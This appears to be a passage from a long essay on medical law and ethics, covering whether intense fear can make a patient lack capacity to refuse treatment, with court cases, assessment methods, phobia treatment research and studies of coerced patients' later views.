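American courts have reached a similar rule through battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without consent. The Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Zaleskas v. Brigham and Women's Hospital* (2020) concerned Donna Zaleskas, who was dying of cancer when she went for X-rays of a painful leg in 2011. The lead technologist promised her mother and sister that he would stop if the pain became too much. From outside the door, they heard her begging. Within hours, her sister wrote that Donna had begged the staff to stop, but at a deposition more than five years later she was no longer sure she had heard the word "stop". The technologist said that Donna had never asked to stop, and that it was never appropriate to continue after a patient had asked.

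A lower court had dismissed the case without a trial, but the Appeals Court revived the battery claim. It held that continuing may be battery if the patient has unambiguously withdrawn consent and it is medically feasible to stop. Complaints of pain are not enough to withdraw consent, but a jury could find that saying "stop", or words to that effect, was enough. The court took this test from the 1964 Georgia case Mims v Boland, which courts in Kentucky, Nebraska, Tennessee and Virginia had also followed.

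The Georgia test is hard for frightened patients to meet. It requires "unquestioned responses from a clear and rational mind", and Ciarlariello, who was hyperventilating on the table, could hardly have given them. The Massachusetts judges quoted the phrase in describing the Georgia test but left it out of their own rule. Their case was about pain, so it remains unclear whether a Massachusetts doctor may disregard a "stop" said in panic. They did cite a federal case from Alabama in which a woman had screamed at staff to stop inserting an intravenous line, and the claim depended on whether her screaming had revoked her consent.

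The Canadian and American rulings together support a rule that, where stopping is safe, the doctor should treat "stop" as effective at once, without first judging how clearly the patient is thinking. The doctor should then find out what she meant and get her agreement again before going on. This is stricter than American law, under which a doctor who carries on through an ambiguous cry may not be liable for battery. But a safe pause takes a few minutes and gives the patient a chance to say what she wants, whereas the Zaleskas family was still in court more than eight years later over whether Donna had said "stop".

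Nobody can properly assess a patient's capacity in the seconds after she screams. Pausing allows the assessment to wait until someone can talk to her, and often makes it unnecessary because she agrees to continue.

### When the patient keeps refusing

According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Ian Shine, administrator vs. Jose Vega & another* (1999), Catherine Shine was 29, had had asthma for most of her life and knew a great deal about it. Her attacks came on and cleared quickly. On the morning of 18 March 1990, after a severe attack, she let her sister Anna take her to Massachusetts General Hospital on condition that staff gave her only oxygen. Someone at the hospital assured Anna that Catherine would get only oxygen.

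Staff gave her a mask that delivered oxygen and medication. It gave her a headache, so she took it off and said she wanted to leave. A blood test showed that she was very sick. Dr Vega, the emergency physician, wanted to intubate her, which means passing a tube down the windpipe so a machine can deliver oxygen to the lungs. She resisted, and he agreed to try the mask for longer. Anna called their father, a doctor in England who had treated Catherine as a child, and he urged the hospital to listen to her.

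At about 7.40, when the doctors had left the sisters alone, Catherine told Anna to run. A physician and a security guard caught them at the exit. Vega had Catherine's arms and legs strapped down, and staff intubated her about 45 minutes later. He had never discussed the risks and benefits of intubation with her. By then a second blood test had shown some improvement, but he had not read it, and he later testified that it would not have changed his mind.

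She went home the next day. Her family said she had nightmares, cried constantly, could not work for months and swore she would never enter a hospital again. In July 1992 she had another severe attack at home and did not want to go to hospital. Her brother called an ambulance after she lost consciousness, and she died after two days of treatment. Her father sued, arguing that the forced intubation had made her afraid of hospitals and that this fear had delayed her treatment. The hospital's experts replied that she would probably have died in 1990 on oxygen alone, and that her treatment could not have caused post-traumatic stress disorder. The court did not have to decide who was right, and the intubation may have both saved her life in 1990 and contributed to her death in 1992.

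At trial, the judge told the jury that patients may refuse treatment except in a life-threatening emergency, and the jury found for Vega and the hospital. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ordered a new trial because that instruction misstated the emergency exception, the rule that lets American doctors treat some patients without consent.

The emergency exception lets a doctor presume that the patient would agree to treatment. LSU Law Center's *The Emergency Exception* bases this on the idea that a reasonable person would not want to go without necessary care merely because they were too incapacitated to consent. The Massachusetts court therefore limited the exception to patients who are unconscious or otherwise incapable of consenting, when there is also no time or opportunity to ask a family member. Catherine was awake and saying no. If she had capacity, the danger to her life gave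 Vega no right to overrule her.

The court left it to a new jury to decide whether Catherine had capacity. Vega testified that she was too confused to appreciate how ill she was, and he took her combativeness, refusal and attempt to escape as signs of confusion. His view had some basis, since a severe asthma attack can starve the brain of oxygen, but a capable patient who did not want a tube down her throat might also argue and run. The court allowed doctors to count a refusal of life-saving treatment as some evidence of incapacity, but not as proof. It also called the evidence that Catherine could consent "compelling" and noted that, even if she could not, her family was readily available. Someone could have asked them during the 45 minutes she spent in restraints.

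LSU Law Center's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?* describes a patient who behaved much as Catherine did. After a car accident, a doctor wanted to perform an invasive test on the patient's abdomen. The patient became belligerent and tried to leave, so staff restrained and sedated the patient and performed the test. The patient's blood alcohol level was 0.233%, which was some evidence of impairment apart from the refusal. Doctors have no such measurement for terror, so they are more likely to rely on the refusal and the struggling as evidence of impairment.

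LSU Law Center's *Refusal of Care* advises doctors who think a refusal should not stand to go to court when the patient refuses. They may not restrain or drug the patient, or wait for them to pass out, and then call it an emergency. The 1999 ruling still stood in 2020, when the Massachusetts Appeals Court cited it for the rule that doctors must respect a capable patient's refusal even of treatment that could save their life. In the notes she left, Catherine proposed something like the warning police give suspects, "a formal procedure whereby doctors must gain consent and can't misuse power".

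### A refusal based on fear

In re Yetter is a 1973 Pennsylvania case in which a patient's refusal of surgery went to court. Maida Yetter was a patient at Allentown State Hospital, a psychiatric institution, and her doctors wanted to operate for suspected breast cancer. She refused because she was afraid; an aunt had died after a similar operation. Her brother asked the court to appoint a guardian who could consent for her. By the hearing, she was also giving delusional reasons, including that surgery would stop her having babies, though she was about 60.

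Judge Williams declined to let a guardian authorise the operation. He found that the patient had been competent when she first refused, and that a competent adult may turn down treatment even if everyone else thinks the choice is foolish. Her fear of dying as her aunt had did not count against her, because someone can weigh such a fear against the danger of cancer, even if they give it too much weight. In the English judges' view, MB's fear of the needle had left her unable to weigh anything.

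The ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts, and much depended on the order of events. If Yetter had first refused after the delusions appeared, the judge would have had no competent decision to protect. The following year, the judge in another Pennsylvania case, *In re Null*, described *Yetter* as a case about someone who had refused while competent, and did not follow it because the woman in *Null* had agreed to surgery. She had limited mental ability, but she testified that she understood the operation would leave her unable to have more children.

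## How do clinicians judge a frightened patient?

When a frightened patient refuses treatment, the doctors treating them usually decide whether to accept the refusal, and few cases reach a judge. In harder cases, the doctors ask a liaison psychiatrist, who sees patients on a general hospital's medical and surgical wards. The steps recommended in published advice are mostly the same, but little of that advice is specifically about fear.

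### The steps of an assessment

The assessor starts by naming the exact decision, for example whether to have this operation today. "Medical treatment" is too broad.

Doctors should treat whatever is clouding a patient's thinking before judging their capacity. *Influence of Psychiatric Symptoms on Decisional Capacity in Treatment Refusal* (Baruth and Lapid, 2017) advises treating reversible causes, such as delirium from a metabolic disturbance, then assessing again, and also recommends simpler explanations and visual aids. Both steps can make a large difference, judging from studies reviewed in *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024). In one study, 24.3% of patients lacked capacity on admission but only 5.4% did at follow-up. In another, about a quarter of patients could not express a choice about medication, and this rose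 to 37.5% when they received more information.

Fear may be the treatable cause of a frightened patient's impaired capacity. In *Decision-Making Capacity in a High-Acuity Operative Setting*, Noe, Hill and colleagues (2026) suggest postponing a formal assessment while distress is extreme, if delay is safe. They also recommend telling patients early about procedures they might need, so that they don't first hear about one in an operating theatre.

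The assessor then asks the patient to explain the choice. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting* (McNeilly, Maggiore et al., 2025) provides sample questions for American ambulance crews: what the medical problem is, what could happen with and without treatment, why the patient doesn't want it, and what matters most to them in deciding. The last two are probably the most useful for judging fear. Someone who answers "I'd rather risk dying than be cut open awake" has at least compared the options. Someone who only repeats "I can't" may be unable to compare them, or may be too upset to talk, in which case the assessor should come back later.

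A patient's earlier wishes and other people's knowledge of the patient can help explain a puzzling refusal. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2022) describe an elderly man who refused painkillers on religious grounds, so staff wondered whether he was psychotic. A psychiatrist learned that he had been devout all his life and invited a priest to meet him. The priest thought the refusal fitted the man's faith, and the psychiatrist concluded that he had capacity. A refusal that departs from someone's earlier values is harder to interpret, because people can change their minds. Noe and colleagues advise asking whether the patient has a coherent and plausible reason for the change before assuming incapacity.

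Finally, the assessor records the reasons. Without them, nobody can tell later whether the assessor tested the patient's thinking or just disliked the choice. McNeilly and colleagues cite a study of refusals in which 32% of the records contained nothing about the patient's capacity or conditions that might have impaired it.

Some psychiatrists skip a capacity assessment when its result would not change what happens to the patient. For example, if nobody could safely force a patient through months of dialysis, a finding of incapacity would not get the patient treated. The psychiatrist may do more good by looking for a treatment the patient will accept.

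### What psychiatrists do about extreme emotion

Kane and colleagues interviewed 26 senior liaison psychiatrists in 2018, 13 from England, 10 from Scotland and 3 from New Zealand. They asked each for the cases in which capacity had been hardest to judge, and collected 73. One recurring difficulty was extreme but passing emotion. These cases included patients who refused treatment after an overdose, or just after learning that they had a life-changing spinal injury or a cancer that had spread. Some psychiatrists also mentioned phobias.

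The psychiatrists were unsure how the law applied to such patients. One asked, "Is extreme anxiety, anger, distress an impairment of mind?" and thought it could be, depending on the decision. Others said emotional patients can still make choices that are right for them, and worried that overruling them would return doctors to paternalism. But when a choice was irreversible, some feared the patient would think differently after calming down.

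To resolve these cases, the clinicians delayed the assessment where they could, brought in colleagues with other skills, and checked whether the decision fit the patient's values. One psychiatrist judged on the spot how overwhelmed the patient was and how likely their wishes were to change. Another, when called to people who had harmed themselves, first set capacity aside and tried to help, and returned to the legal test only if the patient still refused treatment at the end. Psychiatrists started months ahead with pregnant women who feared needles, offering psychological treatment and helping them write down what should happen if they needed life-saving treatment while giving birth.

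Predicting a change of mind is the most questionable of these methods, because a patient who will probably agree tomorrow may still have capacity today. The prediction is more useful for deciding whether to wait. Kane and colleagues also relied on the psychiatrists' own accounts and did not follow up the patients, so nobody knows how often such predictions were right.

### Treating a fear of needles

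Needle phobia has better-tested treatments than most fears that lead people to refuse care. The main one is exposure therapy, in which the patient faces needles in small steps, perhaps starting with a picture, and learns that they can cope. Unlike most anxiety disorders, needle phobia can cause a sharp drop in heart rate and blood pressure, so some patients faint. Therapists often combine exposure with applied tension, in which these patients learn to raise their blood pressure by tensing their muscles at the first signs of faintness.

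*Automated virtual reality therapy to treat needle fears (trypanophobia) in adolescents* (Freeman, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested both techniques in a virtual school. Teenagers first looked at needles in a museum, then burst balloons and injected a penguin, and finally received a vaccination in a virtual arm. The programme took two to three hours, usually spread over about three sessions. The trial randomly assigned 60 adolescents aged 12 to 15 to the therapy or to no treatment. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 72, the treated group's fear fell by about 14 points more than the untreated group's, a very large effect (a standardised difference of 1.34), and the benefit lasted until the final check at six weeks. But the trial measured only what the teenagers reported, and did not test whether they would accept a real injection.

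In *Large-Group One-Session Treatment*, Wannemueller, Fasbender and colleagues (2018) treated 40 very fearful people in a single group session, with a real blood draw before and after. They found medium to large improvements, but they compared people with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement may have come from having been through the first blood draw.

Freeman and colleagues conclude that exposure and applied tension probably reduce fear of needles a great deal, although the trials are generally of low quality and very few patients can get the treatment. In *Prevalence, causes, impacts, and management of needle phobia*, an international survey, about 75% of 1,325 people with needle fear had never sought help. Over 90% thought that smaller needles, distraction or relaxation would make them less afraid. Respondents to a survey in Saudi Arabia and Egypt, *Prevalence, factors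 associated and management of needle phobia among the general population*, also mentioned numbing creams. These are opinions about what helps, which are weaker evidence than trial results.

Some patients will also agree to be sedated, as the expectant mother with agoraphobia did. But sedatives can dull a patient's understanding, as they did with Giovanna Ciarlariello, so doctors should settle what the patient agrees to before giving the drug.

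MB first refused a needle about seven weeks before her case went to court, which was long enough for a course of treatment like the one Freeman and colleagues tested. Nobody can say whether it would have worked for her, but trying it would have been much milder than using force.

### The MacCAT-T interview

The best-known structured way to assess capacity is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a 20 to 25 minute interview, approximately, built on Appelbaum and Grisso's four abilities. The clinician explains the patient's condition and options, then asks questions and scores the answers. Patients can score up to 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciation and 8 for reasoning, and the clinician also checks whether they can express a choice. There is no total score or pass mark, and the clinician uses the scores as one part of a wider judgment.

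The interview mostly tests intellectual abilities. According to *Competence to Consent and Its Relationship With Cognitive Function*, a review of research on schizophrenia, the interview does not assess the emotional side of deciding. Fear could still affect the results indirectly, by making it harder for patients to follow an explanation or compare options, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, interviewed 56 patients by telephone shortly before their treatment began. Average MacCAT-T scores were low for understanding (3.33 out of 6) and reasoning (4.84 out of 8). About half of those who completed an anxiety questionnaire had clinically relevant symptoms. The researchers found no significant link between anxiety and MacCAT-T scores, though more anxious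 patients felt more torn about their decision. Among psychiatric inpatients, Marcó-García and colleagues found that anxiety and depression were associated with better capacity, perhaps because these patients have more insight into their illness. But in *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, more anxious patients scored lower on understanding, appreciation and reasoning.

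All three findings come from comparing more anxious people with less anxious ones, so they don't show how one person's thinking changes between a quiet room and an operating table. MB would probably have done well on the MacCAT-T when the psychiatrist saw her, about an hour before she panicked. Once she was on the operating table, nobody could have given her a 20-minute interview.

The psychiatrists in Kane and colleagues' study described a similar problem in patients with brain damage who "talk a good game" but cannot act on what they say. The psychiatrists looked at how these patients behaved in daily life and asked them about that behaviour in the interview. The same approach should work for a phobia. An assessor could ask what happened the last time someone brought out a needle, and what the patient thinks will be different this time.

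### How often do assessors agree?

Researchers often report agreement between assessors as kappa, which is 1 if the assessors always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. In Cairns, Maddock and colleagues' *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric inpatients* (2005), two interviewers saw each of 55 patients one to seven days apart, guided by the MacCAT-T. Their kappa was 0.82. If half the patients had lacked capacity, that would mean the interviewers agreed on about 50 of the 55.

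Marcó-García and colleagues found ten later studies with similar or better results. Nine reported agreement from 0.80 to above 0.95 on kappa or comparable measures, and the tenth reported only that agreement was at least 0.75. They conclude that assessors can judge capacity reliably.

These figures probably understate how hard it is to judge a frightened patient. In most of the ten studies, the assessors shared a single interview, so they judged the same answers given in the same mood. They also used structured tools, which many ward doctors do not. Earlier research suggests that assessors disagree more when capacity is borderline or fluctuating, as it often is in someone who panics, but the ten studies did not report which patients the assessors disagreed about.

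Assessors may also agree because they apply the same standard, and a different standard can produce very different results. Using a strict cut-off on the MacCAT-T, researchers classed 1.86% of 215 Irish inpatients as wholly incapable, but 34.9% lacked capacity under the criteria of Irish law.

Clinicians can agree on a judgment and still be wrong. Baruth and Lapid report that doctors sometimes miss as many as 58% of cases of incapacity. Doctors may also be too quick to suspect incapacity in patients who refuse treatment. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (Okai, Owen and colleagues, 2007) found that refusing treatment was among the strongest predictors of being judged to lack capacity. Patients who cannot weigh information may refuse more often, but assessors may also look harder for incapacity in someone who refuses.

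### Ten assessments of one young man

Theis (2025) had to resolve an unusually open disagreement in *Blackpool Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v GWS and others (Capacity)*. The case shows how assessments go wrong, although panic was not the issue. GWS was 18 and had used ketamine since he was 12, which had badly damaged his bladder. He needed stents, small tubes that kept his kidneys draining, and they were months overdue for replacement. If the stents blocked, he would have about 48 hours before he risked serious kidney damage or death. He accepted that he needed the operation but wanted to leave hospital first, or at least a guarantee that he could go home straight afterwards.

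Professionals had assessed his capacity at least ten times in just over five months.

| Date in 2025 | Assessors | Decision | Had capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Safeguarding practitioner | Care for low weight, hygiene | Yes |
| 22 January | Same practitioner, consultant, dietician | Refusing antibiotics by drip | Yes |
| 27 March | Same practitioner | Not specified | Yes |
| 14 May | GP | Medical treatment | No |
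| 15 May | Safeguarding practitioner, community sister | Blood tests | Yes |
| 30 May | Matron, safeguarding practitioner | Leaving hospital | Yes |
| 12 June | Two safeguarding practitioners | Unclear | Yes |
| 13 June | Two psychiatrists, two mental health professionals | Care and treatment | No |
| 20 June | Psychiatrist acting as court expert | Mainly nutrition and antibiotics | Yes |
| 22 June | Another psychiatrist | Treatment, including the stents | No |

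Some of these conclusions are compatible. GWS may have been unable to decide about his treatment as a whole on 14 May but able to decide about a blood test the next day. But several assessments were poor. On 13 June, four people, three of whom he had never met, questioned him for 20 to 30 minutes. Hours earlier, he had watched the funeral of a man he thought of as his grandfather. One of the four later told the court that she had challenged him about always putting off the decision, but she had not written this down. She agreed that the assessment should have taken three or four visits.

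The court's expert, Dr Glover, spent an hour with GWS but barely discussed the stents. After reading more of GWS's records, Glover still thought GWS had capacity, though only "by a fine margin", and expected other psychiatrists to split equally on the question.

Theis ruled in July that GWS lacked capacity, "on a fine balance", to decide about the stents or about leaving hospital before they were replaced. GWS understood the information, but he would not engage with his surgeon's warning that a blockage might cause no symptoms. When the surgeon pressed him, he answered that he felt fine or would take responsibility. Theis attributed this to a combination of ADHD, post-traumatic stress and ketamine dependence, made worse by his frailty and two recent bereavements. She decided it was in his best interests to have the operation and to stay in hospital until then.

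The Official Solicitor, who represented GWS, argued against inferring incapacity from a deeply unwise choice. That argument has some force because GWS had another reason to bargain. Staff had noticed that he resisted care when he felt excluded from decisions, and he told them he did not trust the hospital or the courts to let him go home. Psychiatrists in Kane and colleagues' study had met patients who refused treatment to regain some control, and who sometimes agreed once staff gave it to them. But GWS planned to return if he became ill, and he never addressed the risk that a blockage would cause no symptoms.

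### When there is little time

Noe and colleagues describe a 52-year-old man with a badly swollen throat. Surgeons tried to pass a breathing tube while he was awake, but blood and secretions blocked their view. They then proposed an awake tracheostomy, cutting an opening into his windpipe while he was conscious. He told them to stop and became more agitated as they explained that he might die. They stopped, and psychiatrists assessed him in the recovery area. He was alert, met all four of Appelbaum and Grisso's criteria for capacity and chose antibiotics and steroids, which worked. He had refused because he feared pain, was unsure about complications and did not feel short of breath.

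He could easily have been unlucky, and his recovery does not prove that he had capacity. But he was breathing well enough with a little extra oxygen, and another treatment was available, so his doctors could stop and assess him away from the operating table.

Ambulance crews have fewer options. In the United States, patients decline treatment or transport in about 5 to 10% of emergency calls. The checklist McNeilly and colleagues recommend covers vital signs, blood sugar, alcohol, injuries and psychiatric problems, but has no separate entry for fear. Crews should phone a doctor when a refusal looks dangerous, and tell patients who stay behind that they can call again if they change their minds.

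If the crew and doctor are still unsure about a patient's capacity, McNeilly and colleagues advise the crew to do what they think is best for the patient and record why. They add that courts tend to side with professionals who act in good faith. The advice comes close to reversing the presumption of capacity. This is a particular problem for frightened patients, because a crew with only a few minutes will often be unsure whether they can decide.

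## What does intense fear do to choices, and do people later agree with being overruled?

The judges in *Re MB* assumed that MB still wanted a healthy baby and that panic had changed only what she would accept. People who defend overruling a frightened patient often add that the patient will be glad of it later. Researchers have studied both ideas, but the most relevant evidence comes mostly from people in pain, under laboratory stress or in psychiatric hospitals.

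### Changing preferences in labour

Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked a small group of women about anaesthesia before, during and after labour. They preferred to avoid it beforehand and in early labour, but wanted pain relief during active labour. A month after the birth, they again preferred to avoid anaesthesia.

A discount function describes how much less people value something the longer they have to wait for it. A common version is V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the discounted value, A is the full value, D is the delay and k is how steeply the person discounts. Suppose a woman values pain relief at 50 points and an unmedicated birth at 80, and her k is 1 per day. She would feel the relief at once but the satisfaction of an unmedicated birth a day later. Thirty days before labour, the relief is worth 50/31, or about 1.6 points,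 and the unmedicated birth 80/32, or 2.5. In labour, the relief is worth the full 50 and the unmedicated birth 80/2, or 40. She now prefers pain relief, although the full value she places on each option hasn't changed.

So a choice can change while the values behind it stay the same, but we can't tell from the formula which choice to respect. The women's return to their original preference counts against the idea that they simply hadn't known how much labour would hurt, unless they had forgotten the pain by then. The Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Pain During Childbirth Tied to Intensity* reports that mothers who had an epidural rated their pain at around 70 two days after the birth and about 65 at two months. The researchers suggest that a less painful ending makes mothers remember the whole labour as less painful.

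Few people would refuse a woman in labour an epidural because she had earlier said she didn't want one. If changing her mind under pain were enough to show that she lacked capacity, her request would be as suspect as MB's refusal. The study was also small, and it concerned pain, which may affect decisions differently from fear.

### How calm people misjudge fear

The economist George Loewenstein uses the term "empathy gap" for people's failure to predict how they would choose in a different emotional state. Calm people underestimate how much a strong emotion would affect them, and people feeling a strong emotion underestimate how differently they will feel once it passes.

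*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers offered people $5 to dance to "Super Freak" in front of a large audience. Of the people who only imagined the offer, 31% thought they would accept, but just 8% of those who really faced it did. The average price people wanted was $21 when the offer was imaginary and $53 when it was real. Those facing a real performance also thought more about being judged, relative to the money.

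Their anxiety drew their attention to the thing they feared, much as the psychiatrist described in MB's case. Most of the calm group would have refused too. Someone who will dance for $53 is still weighing embarrassment against money, though at a different rate from a calm person. In the severe phobia Wilkinson describes, no amount of money would be enough. The experiment is good evidence that anxiety changes choices, but it provides no evidence that anxiety stops people from weighing things up.

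Less evidence exists about the opposite case, in which people in an aroused state predict how they will think or act once calm. Van Boven and colleagues suspect that researchers have concentrated on what people do while aroused because it matters for problems such as addiction. A terrified patient who insists that she will never agree is making a prediction of the less-studied kind.

Empathy gaps also affect how people judge others. Researchers at a campus gym asked people about hikers lost without food or water. Of those who had not yet exercised, 57% thought the hikers would find thirst more unpleasant than hunger, compared with 88% of those who had just exercised. Familiarity can mislead as well. People who had copied out a joke five times expected others to find it less funny on first hearing than people who had copied it once did.

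An anaesthetist who handles needles all day may similarly underestimate a patient's fear. The anaesthetist may then do too little to help, expecting the patient to pull herself together, or may be so baffled by her refusal as to mistake it for incapacity.

### Acute stress in the laboratory

*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) combined 11 experiments on whether stress makes people impatient. Typical stressors were holding a hand in near-freezing water, or giving a speech and doing arithmetic in front of evaluators. Participants then chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Stress made no reliable difference (the average effect was −0.18 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.57 to 0.20), though a moderate effect remains possible. An earlier analysis of 16 studies had found that stressed people were more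 impatient, but only a minority of those studies had deliberately stressed people and compared them with an unstressed group.

This null result offers limited reassurance about a patient on an operating table. Forbes and colleagues left out experiments in which people made their choices during the stressor, and those that used the threat of electric shocks to make people anxious. They also excluded people with psychiatric diagnoses, which would include diagnosed phobias. The result is about ordinary people choosing between sums of money after an unpleasant experience.

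The evidence of impairment is stronger for cognitive control, which people use to resist impulses and settle conflicts between options. Forbes and colleagues cite many studies in which acute stress weakened it, although in one experiment stressed people could still exercise control when the researchers told them to. If that holds for patients, a calm prompt to go back over the options might restore some of that control. Forbes and colleagues also cite research linking a stress-related rise in the hormone cortisol to trouble imagining future events. A frightened patient may need to do this to picture what will happen if she refuses.

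Findings on stress and risk-taking are mixed. In the brain-imaging study *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, people gambled less after stress, contrary to an earlier meta-analysis by Starcke and Brand. In *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2024), stressed men chose long-term rewards less often and adjusted less to changes in risk.

In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three well-known experiments with 780 Americans. The theory they tested predicts that fearful people are more pessimistic about risk and angry people more optimistic. The results supported it for people's general optimism about risk, but not for their willingness to take risks or their judgments about bad events. The experiments concerned people's general level of fear, so they are weak evidence about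 sudden panic.

The experiments don't support a general rule that stressed people cannot make decisions. They also can't show how the most severe panic affects decisions, because ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers make volunteers as frightened as MB was in the operating theatre.

### What women in labour understand and remember

Epidurals offer a more realistic test, because anaesthetists often have to explain the risks to women who are already in severe pain. In Affleck (1998), *Recall of Risks Following Labor Epidural Analgesia*, 101 women in active labour heard a standard explanation and answered questions about it within a day. They recalled two risks on average; 87% remembered at least one, and 12% remembered four or more. Women in severe pain did no worse than the others, and Affleck concluded that the women's recall resembled that of other patients.

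Later studies disagree about how much women take in:

- *Impact of nitrous oxide use on parturient recall of neuraxial analgesia risks* (2024) followed 403 women having their first baby. Of four risks that staff had described, 3% of the women who had used nitrous oxide, a pain-relieving gas, recalled all four without prompting. So did 6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.
- Jackson and colleagues surveyed 60 women in active labour, according to *Issues of informed consent for intrapartum trials*, and concluded that they were as able to give informed consent as other patients.
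- *Women's and midwives' views on the optimum process for informed consent* concerned women whom researchers had recruited to a study during labour. None could recall the information or the discussion. An epidural didn't help, because exhaustion took the place of pain.

Recall is a poor measure of capacity. The English test requires only brief retention, and many patients who are not in labour forget most of what their doctors tell them. A woman could also recite all four risks the next day without having weighed any of them.

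Interviews give a better idea of whether women weighed the risks. For *Patient perception of consent processes for epidural analgesia in induction of labour* (2025), Nitzani, Nicholls and colleagues interviewed 14 women, nearly all within four days of the birth. Several had told the anaesthetist that they had read the leaflet about risks when they hadn't, because they didn't want to delay the epidural. One said of her contractions that she "would have done anything to make them stop". But most had asked for the epidural before the pain became severe, so they had made up their minds before they formally consented.

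Skipping a leaflet to get pain relief sooner may be a good decision, particularly for someone who has already read about epidurals, but ignoring a large risk of death would be different. In *Maternity healthcare professionals' experiences of supporting women in decision-making*, an anaesthetist claimed that some screaming women would not be listening even if staff told them the risk of death was one in two. Nobody has tested that claim, but it describes what the courts look for, which is an inability to weigh information.

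Wada, Charland and Bellingham (2018) reviewed 20 studies in *Can women in labor give informed consent to epidural analgesia?* and found too little evidence to answer that question. They recommend explaining pain relief to women during pregnancy and taking particular care over consent. Given this uncertainty, a woman in labour should still be presumed able to decide. General research on labour could not show that a particular woman is unable to.

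### Do people approve afterwards?

Most evidence about people's later views comes from psychiatric patients whom doctors admitted or treated against their will. Psychiatrists sometimes call the expectation that these patients will later be grateful the "thank you" test. *Coercion in psychiatric care* summarises a review by Katsakou and colleagues, which found that between 33% and 81% of patients, depending on the study, later thought their admission justified or their treatment beneficial. This range is wide enough that both supporters and critics of coercion can cite studies in their favour.

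*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* is the largest of the follow-ups described here and covered ten European countries. Researchers interviewed 1,353 involuntary patients three months after admission, about two thirds of the original group. Of these, 62.6% approved of their admission and 37.4% disapproved. Among patients whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7% approved, compared with 64.6% of the others, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. They found no significant link between approval and either seclusion or physical restraint.

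An English study, *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, was less favourable. Researchers interviewed 778 involuntary patients within a week of admission but reached only some of them a year later. Of those, 40% thought their admission had been justified. Patients who had been functioning better at admission were less likely to think so. This is a concern when overruling people with borderline capacity, because the patients most likely to object afterwards may be those who were closest to being able to decide.

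Patients can also accept that an admission was necessary without being glad of it. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of South African patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been admitted. Many patients in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* also came to see inpatient or compulsory care as necessary, particularly for restoring their nutrition, but viewed it negatively overall.

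### Lasting harm

Some patients describe coercion as a serious injury. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a study by Eriksson and Westrin in which 51% of committed patients said at follow-up that someone had violated them as a person during their care. So did 38% of voluntary patients, which suggests that much of the distress comes from how staff treat patients, whatever their legal status. The South African researchers mention a Greek study in which 80% of participants considered measures such as seclusion unnecessary and traumatising.

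Other patients find the same kind of treatment a relief. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of interview studies, quotes one who had felt unable to cope and was grateful that staff took over: "I really felt cared for."

These figures do not measure how many patients developed a trauma disorder, which is different from feeling violated. The number who later avoided care is even harder to find out, because researchers who recruit patients in hospitals will seldom meet people who have sworn off hospitals, as Catherine Shine's family said she did.

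### Why later approval proves little

People who drop out can change the result a great deal. In the ten-country study, the researchers did not interview about 675 of roughly 2,030 patients. Overall approval would have been about 42% if all of those patients had disapproved, and about 75% if all had approved. The true figure is probably somewhere between, but angry patients have an obvious reason to refuse an interview with anyone connected to the hospital.

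Treatment may also change the person who judges it. South African patients with good insight were more likely to be relieved or pleased about their admission, but this link is nearly circular because "insight" in psychiatry largely means recognising that one is ill and needs treatment. Patients whose psychosis has cleared may be better judges than before. But a treatment that only made patients more compliant would also raise approval, and researchers couldn't use a survey to tell which had happened.

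This objection is weaker for panic, which fades without treatment. MB agreed to the anaesthetic the next morning, before anyone had operated on her. Any gratitude she felt later would be harder to interpret, because by then she had a healthy son. If the anaesthetic had injured her, she might have condemned the same ruling. People tend to judge a decision by its outcome, which the doctors and judges could not know in advance.

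Approval rates also lack the most important comparison, which is with similar patients whose refusals doctors respected. Many of those patients may be glad too. The man with the swollen throat, for example, recovered without the tracheostomy he had refused. Resentment doesn't prove that an override was wrong either, since people can hate what a treatment involved even if it saved their life.

Neither the treatment nor its outcome can have influenced what a patient wanted before the fear began, so MB's two signed consent forms are better evidence of her wishes than later thanks would have been. But she signed them while calm, and calm people are bad at predicting how fear will affect them.

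## What is wrong with treating fear as a loss of capacity?

Neither a patient's later approval nor what she wanted when calm can settle whether doctors were right to overrule her, so much depends on the capacity test. Some critics think the test is reasonable but doctors and judges apply it unfairly. Others think no test could do what the law requires of this one.

### Only refusals raise questions

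*A critical examination of R v Collins and the pregnant woman's right* (Maclean, 1999) describes S, a 28-year-old veterinary nurse who tried to register with a GP when she was 36 weeks pregnant. She had severe pre-eclampsia, a condition with high blood pressure that can kill mother and baby. She understood the danger but refused to have labour induced because she wanted nature to take its course. Professionals detained her for assessment under mental health law, citing an earlier diagnosis of moderate depression. A judge then declared that doctors could lawfully perform a caesarean. Nobody treated her for a mental disorder while she was detained. In 1998, after the operation, the Court of Appeal held that she had been able to decide all along.

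If S had agreed to go to hospital, probably nobody would have asked whether depression was affecting her judgment. Maclean agrees with the lawyer Barbara Hewson, who called this a catch-22. A woman may refuse only if she has capacity, but doctors treat her refusal as a sign that she lacks it.

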